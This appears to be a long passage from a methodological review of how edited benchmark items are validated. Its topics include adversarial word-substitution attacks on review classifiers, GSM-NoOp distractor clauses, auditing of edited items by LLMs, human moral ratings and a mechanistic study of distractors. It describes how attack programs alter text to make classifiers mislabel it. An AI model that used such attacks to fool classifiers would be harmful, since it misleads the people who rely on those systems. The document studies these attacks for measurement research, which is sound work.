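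An editor's habit can also affect an untrained model's results by narrowing what the test measures. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to prompts with and without a negation. The negation should have ruled out the original answer, but the models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. If editors always reversed the answer by adding "not", such models might fail often, and the tester might mistake their trouble with negation for poor reasoning about the subject of the question. Reversing some answers without a negation would show whether negation was the problem.

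## Do readers find edited text natural and give the intended answer?

An edited item without telltale words can still be a bad test if people find it strange or interpret it differently from the tester. The largest studies of how people read edited text come from research on *adversarial attacks*, programs that change words in a text until a classifier labels it differently. These programs are supposed to preserve the text's meaning, so their changes count as answer-preserving edits.

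### Nine programs that alter reviews

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 adults read film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine programs had altered some of the reviews by replacing words until a classifier labelled a positive review negative or a negative one positive. Each participant read five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones, one at a time. For each review, they said whether it was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

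Participants disagreed with the expected label on 28.14% of the altered reviews, the figure Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise. They also disagreed with it on 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, perhaps because they were careless, the review was ambiguous or the dataset's label was wrong. The alterations therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

More than 17% of the altered reviews may be spoiled, because readers can give a spoiled review the expected label by mistake or by luck. If every spoiled review clearly expressed the opposite opinion, and readers were as accurate as on unaltered reviews, the share would be about 22%. If spoiled reviews instead left readers guessing, so that half still got the expected label, the share would be about 44%.

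The nine programs also differed greatly:

| Program | Reviews given the expected label | Reviews judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |

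The share of expected labels was not significantly lower for the top four programs than for unaltered reviews, but for BAE and CLARE it was barely above chance. Both use a language model to choose words that fit the gap, and in "The food was ___", "terrible" fits as well as "wonderful". This may be why their reviews raised less suspicion than most but often misled readers about the reviewer's opinion.

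Readers judged 60.33% of the altered reviews, and about a fifth of the unaltered ones, to be computer-altered. They were probably more suspicious than usual because they knew a computer had processed some of the texts. Across the nine programs, suspicion had almost no relation to whether readers gave the expected label (the correlation is about 0.1), so a naturalness rating is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

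Replacing fewer words made the reviews look more natural, but readers were no more likely to give the expected label. Keeping an edit small is therefore not enough to ensure that readers give the intended answer.

### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms, one of them TextFooler. Earlier researchers had often asked people how "similar" the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this question inflates the edits' scores, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They do not report scores for the same texts under this question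 and another, so the size of this effect is unclear.

Morris and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that changes made by two programs preserved the original meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the other program, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose.

They then added a grammar check to TextFooler and allowed only replacements much closer in meaning to the original words. On the three datasets where people rated the new edits, the average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. But the program now fooled the classifier in under 20% of attempts, down from over 80%. The stricter limits may also have blocked harmless replacements, so the drop does not show that most of the earlier successes were invalid.

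A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative, so TextFooler's score of 3.28 is compatible with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that participants gave 85.9% of its reviews the expected label. A tester who wants to know whether an edit preserved the answer should ask readers for the answer.

### Why bad edits collect among the failures

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 online workers replaced single words in 170 film reviews, trying to make a classifier mislabel the reviews while keeping their meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's prediction after each attempt. Other people then rated how positive and how natural the edited reviews were.

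The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, but only 58% of those successful edits kept the original sentiment. Four programs that edited the same reviews kept the sentiment in 82% to 93% of their successful edits. Among the successful edits that kept the sentiment, the workers' read about as naturally as the programs'.

This is not a fair measure of human editors in general, because the workers could not rephrase anything and the feedback rewarded any change that shifted the classifier's output, even if it also changed the text's meaning. Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without such feedback.

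Of the workers' edits that did not fool the classifier, 90% kept the original sentiment, compared with 58% of those that did. This difference is expected, because an accurate classifier should change its prediction when an edit reverses the review's opinion. The tester then counts a correct prediction as a failure.

The same thing can happen in a reasoning test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited questions have a wrong answer key. A model is marked wrong on 45 of those 50, mostly for giving the right answer, and on 95 of the 950 sound questions. Bad keys then account for 32% of its 140 failures, though only 5% of the questions have them. If a better model is also marked wrong on 45 of the bad questions but on only 2% of the sound ones, bad keys account for 70% of its failures.

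Checking a random sample of the questions would show the 5% but not the 32% or the 70%. To find those, people would have to solve the questions that the model failed. Including some questions that the model passed, without telling people which are which, would keep them from looking harder for faults in the ones it failed.

### What carries over to reasoning tests

These studies used small classifiers from around 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and programs that searched for words that would make them misclassify the text. People who add a clause to an arithmetic problem usually don't run such a search, so there is no reason to expect the same error rates.

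The tasks differ too. Many words in a review usually point to the same opinion, so readers can often still identify it after a bad replacement. In one review that Mozes and colleagues used, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because of the rest of the text. In Maria's pencil problem, by contrast, one misplaced word could change who ends up with the pencils. But an editor who only replaces "Maria" with another common name is less likely to make a mistake than a program choosing a synonym for "riveting".

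The design of Dyrmishi and colleagues' study is more useful here than its percentages. A tester could mix edited and original problems, have each person solve only one version of each problem, and compare how often people disagree with the answer key on each version. Without the original problems, the tester could not tell errors caused by the edits from people's ordinary mistakes.

### What a sample of 180 items can establish

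Recent benchmarks often contain thousands of edited items, so people usually check only a sample. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited questions and source passages to test whether models decline to answer when the information is unreliable. In one type of edit, the passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Four language models wrote the edits, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved.

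One expert in computational linguistics then checked 180 edits from each of two benchmarks and passed 93.1% from one and 88.3% from the other. The models had unanimously approved all the edits the expert rejected, so their approval did not guarantee a valid item.

With samples of this size, the true share of faulty edits could plausibly be 4% to 12% in the first benchmark and 8% to 17% in the second. Even so, faulty edits probably don't explain most of the models' failures. When a refusal was the correct response, the best model gave the right kind of refusal 73.0% of the time on the first benchmark and 47.4% on the second. Even if it failed on every faulty edit, the share of faulty edits in the expert's samples would account for only about a quarter of its failures on each benchmark.

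Suppose the expert had found no faults at all in 180 edits. The true rate could still be about 1.7%, because a benchmark with that rate would yield a faultless sample of 180 about one time in twenty. In general, if a random sample of *n* items contains no faults, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

maximum fault rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If a sample of 50 items has no faults, the true fault rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. With a sample of 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A fault rate of 1.7% could explain only a small share of the failures of a model that fails 30% of the items, but more than half the failures of one that fails 3%.

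The formula also assumes that the checker notices every fault. If the expert noticed only half of them, finding none in a sample of 180 would still be consistent with a fault rate of up to about 3.3%. A second person checking the same items might reveal that the expert had missed some, but a larger sample would not.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They edited 12,784 valid steps to make them invalid, to see whether the systems would quietly correct the errors. Three language models checked the edits and judged that, on average, 97.8% had worked.

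Four annotators then labelled 219 items, mostly different ones, and agreed with one of the models, GPT-5.2, on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 rejected an edit that the annotator accepted. Cornish and colleagues conclude that the models are stricter than people, and that the true share of failed edits is probably no higher than the models' figure of 2.2%. But nine coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as seven to two about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models are stricter.

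A better reason to trust their results is that no system's main score changed by more than 0.01 on any dataset when they recalculated it without the edits judged to have failed.

### When only a model checks the edits

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited grade-school arithmetic problems in 11 languages. In one set of edits, a program slightly increased one number in each problem, which was supposed to change the answer. To check this, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve each original and edited problem once, and they report no human check.

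Gemini gave the same answer to both versions in 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the language and the set of problems. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that about 10% of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged. An edit can do that, since 130 passengers need three 50-seat buses and so do 131. But Gemini might also have repeated a memorised answer, which is the behaviour the edits were meant to detect. Someone working through the problems by hand could check whether each edit changed the correct answer.

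Liu and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on memorisation, because the old answer may still be correct for some edited problems. With reasoning switched on, the largest model they tested gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 20% of the edited English problems. Gemini also repeated its original answer on 10% of the edited problems in that set. If the old answer was still correct for all of those, half of the apparent recall could have been correct arithmetic.

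Gemini also paraphrased the problems and then solved the paraphrases as a check. A model that misunderstands a phrase in Swahili might write a faulty paraphrase and misread it the same way when solving it. Muhamed and colleagues found some evidence that models approve their own edits more readily. On their first benchmark, models approved 91.0% of their own edits on average, compared with 82.1% when one model checked another's. Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception, approving only 75.7% of its own.

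Using several models to check edited text helps only if they make different mistakes. The lowest agreement between any two of Muhamed and colleagues' models was 0.061, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That suggests the two models applied different standards, although this measure can also be low when both models approve nearly everything. Models trained on similar text may still misread a passage in the same way, and none of them would catch the error.

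### Approving an answer and working it out

The expert who checked *RefusalBench* saw the original text, the edited text, the intended flaw and the instruction for creating it. The models had to work out whether the passage was contradictory, ambiguous or missing information. Muhamed and colleagues did not report how often a person would identify the intended kind of flaw without being told.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests language models that grade the work of AI research assistants. Its annotators see the original and edited texts side by side, along with the intended error, its definition and the scores it should lower, and mark each edit as valid, invalid or ambiguous. This is a good way to check whether an edit followed its instructions, but it reveals little about how someone would read the text without that information.

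In the version of Maria's problem where she is keeping two boxes for her sister, a reviewer who sees the answer 19, with a note that the boxes are still Maria's, will probably approve it. Given only the problem, the same person might answer 7. Approval shows that the reviewer finds 19 defensible, but the test depends on competent readers actually giving that answer.

Solving an item afresh is a stronger check, but it takes several people. If 40% of readers would answer 7 and the rest 19, a single solver would miss the ambiguity 60% of the time by answering 19. Three independent solvers would all miss it about 22% of the time, and five about 8%.

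Some checks ask readers to do more than approve an edit but less than solve the edited problem. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), two students compared the original and edited contexts of an argument. They knew which quality the edit was meant to affect, such as the reliability of a source, but had to say whether it had increased, decreased or stayed the same, or whether the edit was irrelevant. Their accuracy was 75%, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.57. The paper describes the edits as high quality and attributes some of the differences to subjective judgment. The same edits would probably have scored higher if the students had been shown the intended direction and asked to approve it.

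*EST-PRM* (2026) had three graduate researchers review 500 edited chains of mathematical reasoning without telling them the type of edit or the scores that the tested models had given. They judged whether the final answer was unchanged and whether the reasoning was still valid, and their agreement was 0.82. For one type of edit, which added steps, they found that 99.2% of the chains kept the same answer and 96.4% still had valid reasoning. Because they did not know the scores, a model's failure could not influence their view of an edit. But they reviewed finished reasoning rather than solving the problems themselves.

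A few researchers have given people the test itself, including Lewis and Mitchell with their altered analogies and Fascendini and colleagues with their edited riddles. People missed about a fifth of the edited riddles. If Fascendini and colleagues had only asked reviewers to approve the answers, they might have assumed people would score close to 100%.

### Thirty moral scenarios with a few words changed

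A tester can calculate the new answer to an edited arithmetic problem, but has to ask people how they would respond to an edited moral question, because moral judgments can't be calculated.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, started from an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios closely matched people's. They changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes one letter. In one scenario, a person who cut off an elder's beard to "shame" him now did so to "shave" him. They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both.

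The table gives the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, for five of the scenarios:

| Scenario, with the change | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
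| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 | 1.76 | 3.76 | 3.60 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the other three models' by 0.75 to 1.25. Among those three, the average moved by 1.18 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. That extra training seems to have made little difference here.

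Schröder and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals, but only 0.53 with people's ratings of the reworded versions. The model had barely responded to the changes. If the researchers had reused the old human ratings as the answer key, they would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the model rates the reworded scenarios almost exactly as people do.

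A tester could not have guessed how people would rate the edited text. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection sounds dangerous, yet people on average rated it as somewhat ethical. Some may have pictured a helpful push at the start of a crossing, and others may have read "into" as "across". Cutting an hour-long detour to collect a friend to one second made the favour trivial, but the average rating fell only from 3.14 to 3.01.

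People also disagreed more about many of the reworded scenarios. For the man in the wheelchair, the standard deviation rose from 1.01 to 2.67 on a scale from −4 to +4. The average of 1.76 is therefore a poor answer key for a single response, because many competent readers would give answers far from it.

Many of the reworded scenarios are also unnatural, such as one about an elderly mosquito trying to catch a lift. The instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, which makes it less likely that the models were correcting apparent typos. The models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer ones may follow such changes more closely, but testers would need new human ratings to measure this.

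## Is the information added to arithmetic problems irrelevant?

To calculate the answer to an edited arithmetic problem, a tester must first decide which of its numbers matter. Critics have questioned this decision in GSM-NoOp, the best-known test with distractor clauses. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built it in *GSM-Symbolic* to test whether language models understand the mathematics in a problem or imitate solutions from their training data. "NoOp" stands for "no operation", because the added clause should not lead to any calculation.

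### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. To make GSM-NoOp, they gave these templates extra statements that look relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

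All 25 models did worse with the added clauses. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues highlight a drop in accuracy of "up to 65%". This is Phi-3 mini's loss in percentage points, apparently measured from its 83.7% on the original GSM8K test. The model therefore lost nearly four-fifths of its accuracy.

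The prompt normally included eight worked examples from GSM8K before each question. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced these with eight solved versions of the test question without the added clause, or with eight different problems that each contained a distractor clause and a solution that ignored it. Neither change restored the lost accuracy in the models they highlight, although some weaker models did much better with the solved versions of the test question.

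Solved versions of the kiwi problem show how to add up the three days but never mention small kiwis, so a reader could take the new clause to be the point of the new question. The examples whose solutions ignore an added clause are stronger evidence, because they show that such clauses don't count. Llama 3 8B still did no better with them, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They think this may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logical reasoning.

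This conclusion holds only if a competent reader would ignore the added clauses, which is clearer in some of the published examples than in others. In one, Liam buys school supplies at prices given for "now", and the added clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is a mistake on any sensible reading.

Another problem is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer key lists $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. But the word "if" connects the donation to the question, so a reader might think the comparison is between the loaves and muffins that are left. Both o1-preview and o1-mini compared those and answered $39.

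Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so outsiders cannot count how many of its clauses resemble Liam's prices and how many resemble the donated bread. Later researchers have had to write their own versions.

### A replication that threw out most of the clauses

The 2026 replication tested whether models use the added facts because a sensible reader might use them too. Boguraev and colleagues suggest the same explanation for some apparent brittleness. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 questions, using the three published examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable items, on which accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment.

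GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 items (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On these, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss. Claude Opus labelled 36% of the items truly irrelevant, and the drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero. The replicators concluded that the models had reasonably treated the extra facts as possibly relevant.

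These are some of GPT-5.5's verdicts:

| Verdict | Added clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" | It changes no count |
| Kept | "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" | The question is about a later total |
| Rejected | Three of Qasim's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers" | It may change the points total |
| Rejected | "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" | Either price might be valid |

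The clause about Qasim clearly belongs in the calculation, because his total is lower if three of his shots were worth two points instead of three. But a shopper can't work out today's price from last month's sale price. GPT-5.5 rejected the clause about the sale price and kept the one about Luis's days off, although both describe an earlier month. The rest of each question may justify the difference. If it doesn't, the rejected items include fair questions with a tempting distractor as well as faulty ones.

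### What the auditors' disagreement means

The agreement between the two auditors was 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the replicators calculated kappa on the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause. One auditor kept 12.4% of clauses and the other kept 36%, so by chance they would both keep about 4% and both reject about 56%, agreeing on about 61% in total. A kappa of 0.32 would then mean they agreed on about 73% of clauses.

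Because the two auditors accepted clauses at such different rates, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.40. On the same assumption, Claude Opus also kept roughly 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. The low kappa is therefore mostly due to GPT-5.5 being much stricter. The auditors largely agreed on which clauses were safest, but disagreed on how safe a clause had to be to keep it.

Neither auditor is a good substitute for a human reader. A model that would be misled by a clause is also likely to label it relevant, so the filter removes the questions that would have exposed the weakness. Accuracy on the remaining questions would look normal whether the rejected ones were faulty or just hard. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate and reasoned at greater length as distractors became more similar to the question. If the auditors mainly rejected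 clauses close to the question's subject, they made the test easier as well as fairer.

The result for the larger selection counts somewhat against this suspicion. Claude Opus accepted nearly three times as many clauses as GPT-5.5, yet accuracy did not measurably fall. However, Claude Opus also wrote the clauses and was one of the models tested. A modest effect could have gone undetected in the smaller selection, since an accuracy of about 95% on 117 questions has a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

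The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop on the full set. The program took the last number in a response as the answer, as in the original experiment. It would mark "190 kiwis, or 185 without the small ones" wrong, even though this reply answers the question and points out the ambiguity.

### How much of the drop could faulty clauses explain?

A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on valid items and its accuracy on the rest. If *v* is the share of items that are valid:

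overall accuracy = *v* × accuracy on valid items + (1 − *v*) × accuracy on the rest

Suppose GPT-4o solves 63% of all items and 95% of the valid ones, and that 36% of the items are valid, as Claude Opus judged in the replication. Then 0.63 = 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × *x*, where *x* is its accuracy on the remaining items, so *x* is 45%. This is only an illustration, because the 63% and the 36% come from different sets of clauses.

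If instead 90% of the items were valid and GPT-4o solved 65% of those and 45% of the rest, its overall accuracy would again be 63%. The replicators argue that their clauses must resemble the original ones because both sets lowered accuracy by about the same amount. This is weak evidence, because different mixes of valid and invalid items can produce the same overall accuracy.

The formula also gives a minimum share of faulty items. Even if GPT-4o missed every faulty item, about a third of the items would have to be faulty to explain its whole drop from 95% to 63%. The minimum is about 17% for o1-preview and about 78% for Phi-3 mini.

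All the models took the same test, so if faulty clauses explain all the drops, at least 78% of the clauses must be faulty. o1-preview must then have given the keyed answer to about 73% of the questions with faulty clauses. It would be odd for one of the best reasoners to agree so often with a bad answer key. More likely, weaker models were also misled by clauses that a careful reader would ignore.

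### Adding a number without adding a reason to use it

An added clause makes a problem longer, puts another number in it and may suggest another operation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated these effects with control edits. For each template, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractor clauses, and the researchers chose one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. They also wrote a neutral sentence containing the same number, and another with words such as "some" in place of the number. They matched the lengths by adding phrases like "as noted".

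In Maria's pencil problem, an equivalent distractor might be "3 of the pencils are a little shorter than the others". Filler with a number might be "Maria lives at number 3 on her street", and filler without one might be "Maria lives on a street with some trees".

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three open models, writing out their reasoning, lost when a clause was added to the problem. The clause in the last row is relevant and adds a real step to the calculation.

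| Added text | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with a number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Distractor clause | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Relevant clause | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

Llama's accuracy was 95.0% on the original problems, 94.1% with filler that contained no numbers, 89.8% with filler that contained numbers and 78.0% with distractors. Extra length therefore explains almost none of the loss. Filler with numbers reduced accuracy by between about an eighth and a third as much as distractors did, depending on the model. This smaller loss is hard to excuse as the result of a sensible reading, because details such as a house number are clearly irrelevant to counting pencils.

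Most of the loss from distractors depends on what the clause means, which again raises the question of whether the clauses are really irrelevant. Qu and Gomes checked a random sample by hand to confirm that the clauses read naturally, left the answer unchanged and were not too easy to ignore. But they already knew the answers when they checked, and choosing clauses for how well they distract may have favoured ambiguous ones.

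A distractor also reduced each model's accuracy more than a clause that required another step of calculation. The failures are therefore not mainly due to the difficulty of a longer calculation. These are open models from 2024, so the results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would handle the same clauses.

### Where the wrong operation enters

Qu and Gomes also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They divide its work on a word problem into four stages. The table uses the earlier duck-egg problem, in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each.

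| Stage | What the model forms | Janet's eggs | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | The relations, without names or setting | A supply, two uses and a price for the rest | 22 |
| Operation planning | The operations to perform | (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u* | 36 |
| Operand binding | The operations with their numbers | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computation | The answer | 18 | 80 |

To find where in the model distractors cause errors, they used 346 pairs of problems in which the model solved the version with filler containing numbers but failed the version with a distractor. While the model worked on the distractor version, they replaced its internal representation of the problem at one layer with the one from the filler version. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

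Replacement at any layer up to 22 restored it completely. By layer 36, replacement had only about a tenth of that effect, which suggests the model had already taken a wrong plan from the text. The model therefore seems to go wrong in choosing the operations, not in understanding the setting or doing the arithmetic.

Qu and Gomes then examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In the planning layers, they identified 134 heads that pushed the model away from using the distractor and 163 that pushed the model towards using it. Switching off all 297 reduced accuracy to 2% on problems that the model normally solved, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 random heads from other layers. Two annotators who did not know which heads were off classified 91% of the sampled mistakes as planning failures when the planning heads were off, compared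 with 10% when the random heads were off.

Doubling the output of the 134 heads that resisted the distractor corrected 51% of the failures on distractor problems. But doubling random heads corrected 19%, so the model was evidently already close to answering some of these problems correctly. Doubling the heads that favoured the distractor corrected 33%. These heads probably do general planning rather than cause the distraction, as Qu and Gomes acknowledge.

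These findings count against the idea that a model failing such a problem has no procedure for solving it. Qu and Gomes describe a local fault in planning rather than a general breakdown of reasoning. But the findings can't show whether the added clause was irrelevant, because a reader who sensibly decided not to count the donated bread would also add a subtraction to the plan.

### Distractors that cannot affect the answer

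Testers can avoid arguments about relevance by generating problems from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark called GSM-DC. A program first sets the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds quantities outside it.

In a simple example, a campus has 3 shops of one kind, and the number of shops of another kind in a science park is 1 more than that. The question asks for the number in the science park, which is 4. The problem also gives the number of shops on an engineering campus, but its rules make that number irrelevant to the answer under any reading.

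Distractors still lowered accuracy. On problems that required five steps, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 cut the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3 Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues report that final-answer accuracy also fell but remained relatively high. Some of the decline in fully correct solutions may come from unnecessary work, because a solution counted only if it also contained no quantities outside the chain. A person who correctly worked out the number of shops on every campus before answering would lose credit.

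The benchmark improves answer validity but meets the other two conditions somewhat less well. Its sentences are stilted, such as "The number of each Arts Campus's T&T Supermarket equals 3." Its arithmetic is modulo 5, so 4 × 4 equals 1, which adds an unusual auxiliary task demand. Fifteen distractors also make a problem much longer, and the experiment didn't compare them with filler of equal length. A model might fail because it loses track of many similar names, which is a different weakness from subtracting five small kiwis.

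Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on problems with and without distractors. They tested it on problems that contained distractors and did not exceed the length of its training problems. It got every step right on 35.9% of these after training on clean problems, and on 78.0% after training on problems with many distractors. Its accuracy on clean problems was about 82% either way, so training on clean problems evidently taught it to solve them but not to leave out irrelevant information. This fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that models do badly on GSM-NoOp partly because their training problems contained only necessary information.

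### How people handle numbers they don't need

Adults also use numbers they should ignore. In *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022), participants saw the prices of water, chips and gum, were told that Joey bought a pack of chips, and were asked how much he spent. The share who added all three prices was 23% when the prices were $3, $1 and $2, and 37% when they were $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70, even though the second sum was harder. In another problem, Billy has 28 pens and gives away 9 *pencils*, and 27% of people subtracted the pencils from the pens.

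People might have assumed that the experimenter supplied the numbers for a reason. Lawson and colleagues tested this by having 602 online participants choose the three prices from menus before reading Joey's problem. More than half still added all three, including 68% of those who chose from the less convenient prices. The participants had little reason to think that the experimenter had picked the numbers as a hint, though they may still have wondered why the problem mentioned water and gum.

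These results support both sides of the dispute about models. A solver can use an irrelevant number and still be able to reason, since most adults can work out what one pack of chips costs. But Lawson and colleagues think the numbers lead people to start calculating before they have properly represented the problem, and do not regard the error as a reasonable interpretation. Mirzadeh and colleagues say something similar about models.

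Studies of schoolchildren have found effects of different sizes. In *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems* (Muth, 1992), extraneous information reduced the accuracy of 140 American eighth-graders. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021) found little effect among 444 Dutch pupils in the third to sixth grades. An irrelevant number lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 45.0% on one-step problems and from 35.6% to 32.2% on two-step problems, and neither difference was statistically significant.

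Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may meet a wider variety of realistic problems at school. The type of distractor probably matters too. In one problem, 684 cyclists from 10 countries enter a race, 248 drop out, and pupils must work out how many finish. A reader has no reason to add or subtract the number of countries, so it is more like the filler with numbers that Qu and Gomes used than like the small kiwis. The pupils also lost a similar amount, 3 to 4 points compared with the 2 to 8 points that the three open models lost with that filler.

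Comparing models with people on GSM-NoOp would require people to solve problems with the more tempting kind of clause, but no such study seems to exist.

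## What changing the numbers in arithmetic problems measures

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-NoOp from the main GSM-Symbolic set, a larger test that changes only the names and numbers in a problem. Because this larger test adds no facts, nobody has to decide whether an added fact is relevant. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported fall in accuracy is due to chance and whether the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

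### One hundred problems in fifty versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues built their templates from 100 randomly chosen problems. In one, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys, and the solver must work out how many balls were in the tube (14). The template gives each number a range and sets conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole.

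With 50 versions of each problem, the set has 5,000 variants. The researchers read ten variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. They then compared 25 models' accuracy on the 100 originals with their average accuracy on the variants:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |
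| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.0% | 25.6% | −24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 74.6% | +13.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that every model's score declined, but their full results show declines for 22 of the 25 models. Changing only the names left scores close to the originals, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data, and they also take the declines as support for their pattern-matching hypothesis. As recently as November 2026, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* cited the declines as a sign that GSM8K scores partly reflect memorisation.

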